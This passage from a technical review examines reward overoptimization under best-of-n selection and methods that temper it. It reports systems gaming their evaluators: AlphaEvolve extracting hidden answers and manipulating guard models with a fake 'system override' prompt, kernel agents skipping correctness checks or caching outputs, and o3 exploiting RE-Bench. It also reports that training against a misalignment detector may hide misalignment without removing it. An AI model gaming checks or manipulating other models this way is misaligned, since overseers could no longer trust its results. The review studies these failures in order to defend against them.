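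Lawrence Chan pointed out a different weakness of the penalty. Training with it amplifies each output in proportion to exp(reward/w), which has no upper limit, whereas best-of-n has an amplification cap. Suppose there are a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. A filter that picks at random among sentences scoring above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. For a trained model to produce it less than half the time, w would have to be above roughly 7,200, which would make the best ordinary sentence only 1.4% more likely than the worst.

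Jenner suggested that a network might have partly separate mechanisms for producing true outputs and for earning high ratings, and that training could strengthen only the second. Another commenter tentatively replied that training would strengthen both, the rating mechanism only slightly more, so the result would not clearly differ from filtering. Jenner also suspected that filtering looks safer partly because people rarely filter hard enough to get ratings as high as a trained model's.

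Gao and colleagues, whom Buck cited, measured similar gold scores at equal proxy scores, which is evidence against a large general disadvantage for training. Davidad objected that a gold model stands in for a person's quick approval, when what matters is the judgment of people with unlimited time to deliberate.

### Evolutionary search that exploits its evaluator

Evolutionary program search can change the sampler without changing the language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs scored by an automatic evaluator. It shows some of the better programs to a language model, asks for modified versions, scores those, and repeats. Once a program scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, later programs can be built from it, so the exploit no longer has to appear by chance.

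In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. In its usual mode, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of mathematical objects. The model's probabilities do not restrict those objects, so the amplification cap does not apply to them.

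The researchers observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluation instead of solving the problem. One cause was checking a condition at finitely many points when it must hold everywhere. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive at 1,000 points, the search can find a function that drops below zero between them.

In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to evaluate the function at a point or to question a cheap language model that had been given the answer and instructed not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that made the model reveal the function, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract it. The researchers stopped the leak by restricting replies to "yes" or "no", but the answers were still often wrong.

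Another experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards, played by cheap language models, and prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always locate the $110 if the guards followed the rules. These questions earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then found prompts that manipulated the guards. Telling them there had been a system error earned $103, and a fake "system override" ordering them to tell the truth earned the full $110. Each improvement gave the next round a better starting point, which independent samples would not have had.

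An evolved program can also overfit the test cases without any trick. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. One program was optimal on all of those grids but inconsistent on other sizes.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that tracks progress as a procedure simplifies a singular point of a geometric shape. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve cheated by using information that revealed how many steps had passed, a count that changes steadily whether or not the shape is getting simpler.

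### Fast programs that do no work

The same problem is common in optimising GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's calculations on graphics chips. The goal is a kernel that gives correct results faster, so an error in either the correctness check or the timing can produce a huge false gain.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's apology, which said the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this type, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads the supposed output from memory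 that already holds the right answer.

Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) later measured how such flaws affect reported speedups in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel problems. The system generates eight kernels per round, tests the four that language-model checkers rate highest, and shows the model up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all tasks and 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels that exploited the flaws appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

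Better evaluators have not ended the problem. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports agents that stored the first run's output and returned it on later runs, which still passed the correctness checks. Its developers now forbid this kind of caching. While building the *SOL-ExecBench* benchmark at Nvidia, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of an agent's submissions as reward hacking. They removed problems whose specifications could be exploited, added checks for known tricks, and calculated the shortest time the hardware would allow for each task, which helps expose impossible results.

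*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares scores on tests the agents could see with scores on hidden tests, across three leading models. The visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. This share rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate-looking tricks. Asking the agent to criticise its own work reduced the share on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes made things worse.

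### A small n with a model that already cheats

If training has taught a model to game tests, even a small n can be risky. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the evaluation in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The table applies the earlier formula for a known exploit rate to this figure and the 14.5% from SOL-ExecBench. It assumes independent attempts, the same rate on every task, and cheats that always outscore honest work, as a fake 50-fold speedup usually would.

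| Share of single attempts that cheat | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 47% | 71% | 92% |
| 30.4% | 77% | 94% | Over 99% |

These are rough upper estimates, because cheating varies between tasks. If a model always cheated on 30.4% of tasks and never on the rest, best-of-n would return a cheat on 30.4% of tasks at every n. Cheating rates do vary between RE-Bench tasks, and *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* focuses on the most exploitable one, speeding up a fine-tuning script. The SOL-ExecBench agent also revised its kernels repeatedly, so its submissions were not independent.

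Both rates are more than 100,000 times one in a million, so the amplification cap gives almost no protection. A sample count found to be safe on an older model can therefore become unsafe after further training, even with the same scorer.

### Rejecting finished models or training against a detector

Developers can also select among whole models. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) describes a hypothetical list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

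If the developers test only finished models and discard those that fail, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developers train between five and six models to get one that passes.

If they instead penalise failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. The example assumes every misaligned model that fails the test has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then make a small change that hides the misalignment without removing it. The 10% figure depends on a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows directly from the assumptions.

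Rejection is much less useful if aligned models are rare or the detector is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. The methods on the list may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of them work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but developers who keep trying until a model passes end up with an aligned one only 35% of the time, because when no method works they eventually get a false pass.

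Training against a detector could also make aligned models more common. If it raised their share from 10% to 60%, it would work better than rejection even if every model then passed the test. The choice between training and rejection depends on whether training mainly changes the model's goals or mainly hides them. Once developers have trained against the detector, they can't tell which happened from the fact that a model passes.

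Rejection keeps its advantage only if the results do not guide later attempts. Developers who see which models failed will usually adjust their next method, and over many attempts they may find methods that produce models that pass the detector without being aligned. MacDermott acknowledges that this kind of overfitting happens with ordinary validation tests, but considers it a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

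## Selecting less hard

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring sample even if its lead is tiny or implausibly large. A developer can use the same scores more cautiously by choosing partly at random, stopping early, or capping how much selection can favour any output.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the result is equivalent to a single sample. As λ grows, the method approaches best-of-n.

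Suppose the system has three carpet answers, and the reward model overrates the one that recommends bleach.

| Answer | Score | Chance at λ = 1 | Chance at λ = 3 | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague advice | 1 | 9% | under 1% | 0% |
| Blotting and cold water | 2 | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Bleach | 3 | 67% | 95% | 100% |

At λ = 1, the user avoids the bleach advice a third of the time. But this setting would discard the top-scoring answer just as often if that answer were the best one.

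Doubling every score has the same effect here as doubling λ, whereas it makes no difference to best-of-n. A value of λ that works for one reward model may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that as n grows with λ fixed, the rule approaches a "tilted" distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(λ · score). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets the same distribution, which has the highest average score possible for its KL divergence from the base model.

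For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. At λ = 2 and n = 100, this bound is 0.014 nats. At λ = 10, it takes about 55,000 samples to bring the bound down to 0.1 nats. The 1/n rate cannot be improved in general.

Their formula for the selected distribution also implies that, with scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by at most e^λ, however large n is. At λ = 2 this limit is about 7.4, so an exploit that appears in one draft in 1,000 reaches the user less than 1% of the time.

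The convergence result says nothing about true reward, since the tilted distribution makes the best use of the proxy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study the loss in true reward when the proxy has errors. They measure those errors by

(1/β) · log(average of exp(β · error²)),

where the average is over the base distribution. At β = 0 this is the mean squared error, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error on any output. For a reward model that is wrong by 1 point on one output in 1,000 and otherwise exact, the measure is 0.001 at β = 0, 0.31 at β = 10 and 1 in the limit. It can therefore register rare, large errors that the mean squared error almost hides.

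Aminian and colleagues conclude from their proofs and experiments that soft selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. The proofs compare upper bounds on the loss, so they do not guarantee that the rule with the smaller bound has the smaller loss. Soft selection also helped in the robot experiments described earlier. Hard selection is better when the reward model ranks the best candidates correctly, because randomness would sometimes replace the best candidate with a worse one.

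### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each request, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples, so it uses μ + 1 samples on average.

Averaging the best-of-n density n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives the density of the winner's rank:

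(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

At the top rank this equals μ + 1, so the amplification cap is the average number of samples. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule closely approximates the tilted distribution. When the two have the same average score, their KL divergences from the base distribution differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer could therefore use the rule to preview the effect of KL-penalised training without training a model, if that training would also use percentile ranks as rewards.

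Best-of-Poisson does not prevent overoptimization, so μ still has to be chosen well. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, its true reward rose and then fell as the average number of samples grew, much as it did with best-of-n.

HedgeTune is their method for choosing the setting, whether that is n, λ or μ. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, which could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every request. It converts the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, calculates how average true reward changes with the setting, and finds the point where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, with q(u) as the average true reward at rank u, it solves

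∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

For example, suppose true quality equals the rank up to 0.95, and the top 5% of outputs are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average quality of n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1). This is 0.45 at n = 1, peaks at 0.62 at n = 4, and is below 0.01 at n = 100. HedgeTune would return n = 4.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on their artificial case, where the proxy was wrong only among the highest scores. When the top 5% of scores were affected, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

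They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the reward from best-of-n peaked and then declined as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ kept it at the peak. Where the reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scores.

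HedgeTune assumes that the curve has at most one turning point, but it can have several, as an earlier section showed. A point of zero slope may then be a trough or a minor peak. For best-of-n, the estimator from the WebGPT appendix can estimate the whole curve from the same labelled outputs, which would show any additional turning points. Both methods also need enough labels near the top of the ranking. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains, on average, one from the top 0.1%, where a serious defect may lie.

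### Stopping when wrong answers are about to win

Yano and colleagues avoid labels by estimating the turning point from the scores. As the system samples answers to a question, their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. It then puts the fitted means and standard deviations into the earlier crossover formula to estimate n*, the sample count at which the top score among incorrect answers reaches the top score among correct ones.

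Sampling stops once three conditions hold: there are at least 32 samples, the lower-scoring group has the larger spread, and n* is no greater than the number of samples drawn. The system then returns the highest-scoring answer so far.

The table shows accuracy with up to 8,192 samples per question. The third column covers only problems where Yano and colleagues had identified reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, without / with stopping | Reward-hacking problems, without / with stopping | Samples saved |
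|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% / 37.3% | 3.7% / 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% / 37.6% | 17.9% / 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen-based) | 39.5% / 39.4% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 34.3% / 35.0% | 5.7% / 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping saves a fifth to a third of the computation with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it recovers only part of the accuracy lost to reward hacking. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the reward-hacking problems was 16% at 32 samples, and early stopping at 8,192 samples preserves only half of that.

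One reason may be that n* is often well above the n at which accuracy peaks. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the rule would stop near n = 259, but the peak is near n = 15.

If the incorrect answers are the higher-scoring group, the outcome depends on the spreads. When their scores also vary more, the lower-scoring group has the smaller spread, so the rule never stops and behaves exactly like best-of-n, including the steady decline in accuracy. When their scores vary less, accuracy would fall at first and recover at large n, but the rule misclassifies this as reward hacking and may stop before the recovery.

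Stopping before a recovery is a risk in only 1.4% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. They suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least one point, which would lower this figure to 0.4%. These percentages come from labelled answers. In use, the two fitted curves might separate long answers from short ones, for instance, rather than correct answers from incorrect ones.

Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method at equal average budgets. All performed about equally up to 64 samples per question. At 1,024 samples, their rule reached 33.9% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for the best version of the earlier method.

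### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues limit amplification directly. Their algorithm has a setting β, where a larger value means more caution, and works as follows:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over the samples is exactly 1. This quantity is each sample's weight, the factor by which the rule aims to multiply its probability.
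3. Calculate the largest weight any output could have, M = (highest possible score − c)/β.
4. Go through a batch of N samples in order, accepting each with probability weight/M, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose four drafts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β = 0.1. The cutoff is 0.5, because that gives the drafts weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. M is 5, so the algorithm accepts the third draft with probability 20% and the fourth with probability 60%, and never accepts the others. With β = 0.025, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and the algorithm can accept only the top draft.

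If the algorithm accepts nothing, the theoretical version returns one extra, unselected sample. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-n answer instead.

The weights maximise the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, defined here as half the average squared difference between the weights and 1. This penalty suits a reward model with a known mean squared error, because limiting the average squared weight also limits the average error among selected outputs, as in the earlier bound for best-of-n. The weights are linear in the score, so if scores run from 0 to 1, no output's probability rises by more than a factor of about 1/β.

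Once N exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient. N does not appear in this limit. At β = √(ε²/C), all three terms equal √(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound for every possible rule up to a constant.

The guarantee that more samples do no harm only means that true reward cannot fall below a certain level. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above that level. The ideal β also depends on C and ε², which developers seldom know. For C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, the ideal β is about 0.003, and the regret limit is a constant times 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

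The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over single answers from the Phi-3-Mini model. The first figure in each cell is for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β, and the second is for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
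| ARMO-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only its lead with OASST on GSM8K is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The researchers also tuned β but not n, which favoured InferenceTimePessimism. According to Sriraman and Block, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in these experiments, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples. For a fixed β, accuracy hardly fell as N grew, so a developer can tune β once and then use as many samples as the budget allows.

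### Whether it is too cautious

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that InferenceTimePessimism makes too little use of good scores. In their tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, its performance stopped improving early but did not decline, while the performance of best-of-n and soft best-of-n rose higher and then fell.

Best-of-Tails is a selection method based on the argument that the right amount of caution depends on how many candidates score near the maximum. If very few do, hard selection works better because it takes a strong preference for high scores to pick them out. If many do, strong selection adds little and increases the risk from reward model errors. For each prompt, the method uses the highest √N scores to estimate which case applies, then chooses weights between linear ones and the exponential ones used in soft best-of-n.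 With up to 1,024 samples, it reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic rule, and these did not decline as more samples were added.

The criticism may not apply fully to the original algorithm. Hsu and colleagues write the pessimistic rule without a cutoff, so an output's weight is proportional to its score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule can at most double any output's probability, whereas the version with a cutoff can multiply the best output's probability by 20 at β = 0.005. If their experiments used the rule without a cutoff, its early levelling off is unsurprising.

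Best-of-Tails has its own settings that need validation, and its estimates are noisy below about 50 samples. The number of candidates near the maximum score also doesn't show whether they are good, because a cluster of high scores could come from many excellent answers or from many answers that exploit the same flaw in the reward model.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. It draws N samples and returns one at random from the N/M (rounded up) with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, it picks one of the top 20. When N is at most M, the rule is the same as ordinary best-of-n. With many samples, it approaches a quantilizer, a rule that picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution.

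M caps the amplification, so N can grow without making selection stricter. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates one worthless output in 1,000, best-of-1,000 averages a true reward of 0.37. Choosing from the top 1/31 instead averages about 0.95 at N = 1,000 and stays there as N grows.

Sriraman and Block prove that the rule's regret in win rate is at most a constant times

E(M) + M·e + 1/N.

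As before, e is the share of pairs that the reward model misorders, and E(M) is the part of the comparator's distribution that an amplification cap of M makes unreachable. They also construct cases where InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, has many times larger regret by this measure.

The case for the rule is theoretical, and M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where nobody needs protection against a large N.

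### The same defect under each rule

The table compares the selection rules on the HedgeTune example, where quality equals rank except that the top 5% of outputs are worthless. It uses ranks as scores and assumes plenty of samples for the last three rules. The last two columns set every rule's largest amplification to 20, first with this defect and then with a reward model that ranks every output correctly.

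| Rule | Best setting with the defect | Quality at that setting | Amplification of 20, with defect | Amplification of 20, no defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Random choice from the top fraction | top 31% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

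At their best settings, all five rules beat a single sample, which averages 0.45, and they differ only modestly from one another. A poor setting does much more harm than a poor choice of rule. Choosing from the top fraction does best when well tuned, but if M is 20 it selects only worthless outputs. The softer rules lose less because they still return some lower-scoring outputs.

Finding the best settings in the table requires knowing that the top 5% are worthless, which usually means judging the true quality of some high-scoring outputs. Yano and colleagues avoid this step in their stopping rule by assuming that the lower-scoring group is the wrong one, and Best-of-Tails avoids it by using the shape of the score distribution. Neither method can check whether a particular high score is deserved. If the top 5% were excellent instead of worthless, the scores would be the same, so every rule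 would lead to the same choices at any given setting.

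## Correcting the scores before selecting

A system can also lower any score that looks unreliable and then still return the top candidate. Developers have used three warning signs: several reward models disagree about an answer, the answer is unlike the other samples, or it produces unfamiliar patterns inside the reward model. Exploits often show these signs, but exceptionally good answers can too, because both are rare.

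### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answers. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate the uncertainty of a reward model's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine the scores. Mean scoring takes the average, and worst-case scoring takes the lowest. Variance-penalised scoring takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance, so disagreement between the models lowers the result.

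Suppose reward models A, B and C score two answers about a carpet, and λ = 0.5. The table shows the bleach answer twice, with different errors.

| Answer | A | B | C | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blotting and cold water | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bleach, if only A overrates it | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Bleach, if all three overrate it | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

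If only A scores bleach too high, mean scoring still selects it, while the other two rules select blotting. If all three models score it too high, every rule selects it. An excellent but unusual method that only A scores correctly could also get scores of 5, 1 and 1, and those two rules would then reject the best answer.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with open models, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimization, but mean scoring did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels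 and 75% with noisy ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

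Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. On a summarisation task, the summaries they selected beat the base model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but a separate language-model judge also ranked the ensembles above single models.

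Mean scoring performed at or near the top in these experiments, but it failed in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label test. The difference may come from the sample counts, since Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 candidates. Each reward model can also add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants do not affect which answer has the highest mean, but they can change which answer wins under worst-case scoring, so Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable with a training penalty that kept them near zero.

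### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning against ensembles, and found exploits that every member scored highly. In one task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In another, summaries doubled in length. Best-of-n could produce a similar shift with few samples. If 8% of drafts were lists and the ensemble always scored them highest, best-of-9 would return a list 53% of the time.

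They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake. Ensembles that use less compute may be more prone to this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some that attach several scoring layers to one shared network, so their members can differ less.

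Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

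Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all three reward models give an answer a score of 3, its quality could be 3 with no error, or −5 with a shared error of +8. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a checkable answer, or an extra assumption about the errors.

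A test on 120 GSM8K questions used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a very weak generator. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of questions, although 36.7% had at least one correct candidate. Using all five judges raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge. Neither worst-case scoring nor a penalty for disagreement was clearly better than the mean, but with so few correct candidates, the test could easily have missed small differences between the rules.

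### Closeness to the other samples

A system with only one reward model can compare the candidates with one another. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the answer with the highest value of

score + β · (average similarity to all the samples).

They measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. At β = 0 the rule is the same as best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most central answer.

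Suppose three of four drafts recommend blotting and one recommends bleach. The blotting drafts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the bleach draft, and each draft has a similarity of 1 to itself. The average similarity is 0.825 for each blotting draft and 0.625 for the bleach draft. If the reward model scores the bleach draft one point higher than the best blotting draft, β must be above 5 for a blotting draft to be selected.

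Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule with up to 128 samples per prompt and three weak reward models, whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger reward model. The stronger model usually scored the rule's choices higher than those made by best-of-n or similarity alone. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and dataset, so the rule needs tuning, although about ten examples were enough for this. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 8,128 for 128 answers to about 50 million for 10,000.

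Penalising answers to which the language model assigns a low probability did not work as well. Replacing "I will" with "I'll" can change a sentence's probability considerably without changing its meaning, but its embedding stays nearly the same.

This method cannot distinguish an excellent unusual answer from a bad one if both are equally far from the other samples. It would have favoured bleach if three of the four drafts had recommended it.

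### Voting with scores

For problems with a single answer, weighted majority voting groups samples by their final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose six of ten samples give the answer 42 with an average score of 0.5, three give 45 with an average of 0.7, and one gives 17 with the highest single score, 0.95. Best-of-n returns 17, but the totals are 3.0 for 42, 2.1 for 45 and 0.95 for 17, so weighted majority voting returns 42.

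Unlike similarity between texts, this vote can favour an unusual solution that reaches a common answer. But Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that a correct answer few samples reach is at a disadvantage even when the scores are perfect. For example, suppose 10% of samples give the correct answer, which scores 1, and 30% give a partly correct one, which scores 0.5. The partly correct answer then receives an average of 0.15 per sample drawn and the correct one 0.10, so drawing more samples makes the partly correct answer more certain to win. Best-of-n with the same scores would return the correct answer whenever it appeared.

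Di and colleagues propose discarding answers that appear in less than a set share of samples, then choosing the remaining answer with the highest average score. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem, this reached 87.4% accuracy at the best threshold, compared with 83.6% for best-of-n and 86.4% for majority vote. That threshold was 1.5%, so an answer had to appear in at least eight of the 500 samples. An uncommon answer can still be chosen under this rule, but one that appears only once is discarded, whether it exploits the reward model or is the only correct solution.

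*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with scores by drawing many small subsets of the samples, finding the highest-scoring sample in each, and returning the answer that wins most often. If each subset is ten samples drawn with replacement from 100, a single overrated sample appears in only about 10% of the subsets and so can win no more than that share of the votes. The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model.

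Ensembles treat agreement between scorers as evidence of quality, and similarity-based selection does the same with agreement between samples, so neither method corrects an error that the scorers or samples share. If a language model often recommends bleach, similarity-based selection will favor the drafts that do so because they resemble one another. Reward models built from similar training text may also overrate them all.

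### Caution

Yu and colleagues use the reward model's internal features to detect unusual answers. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the features that the reward model computes in its early layers. The training answers come from the language model itself and need no correctness labels. The predictions tend to be worse on unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

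The table shows accuracy at n = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the other two benchmarks also test whether it works on unfamiliar tasks.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

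On GSM8K, caution at n = 512 also beat the reward model's best result at any n (79.3%). Accuracy with caution still fell from a peak of 82.6% at a smaller n.

The method's accuracy depends on which features the small network predicts and how well it predicts them. When it predicted the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but selected worse answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

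Using the penalty alone means selecting the answer with the most predictable features, without using the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, at this sample count, adding the score cut accuracy, as measured by the checker, from 22.1% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that on unfamiliar, difficult problems the reward model gives higher scores to answers with superficial signs of quality.

The reward model's tendency to favour answers that ignore the required format may explain much of the result. The predictor had learned from answers that mostly followed the format, so missing formatting would tend to increase its error. In one example, an answer to a question about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th with caution. It was wrong and lacked the required format. The results do not separate the effects of these two faults. Doing so would require a checker that accepts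 correct answers in any format. A simple filter for badly formatted answers might give part of the same improvement.

Caution can still select an unusually good answer with familiar features, such as a particularly clear solution in the usual style, but the penalty may remove an answer that is good because of an unfamiliar idea. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear model, but they assume that true quality depends only on features the reward model already scores correctly. Under this assumption, unfamiliar features can add error but cannot make an answer better, so the proof does not cover answers that are good because of an unfamiliar idea.

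### When the rare answer is right

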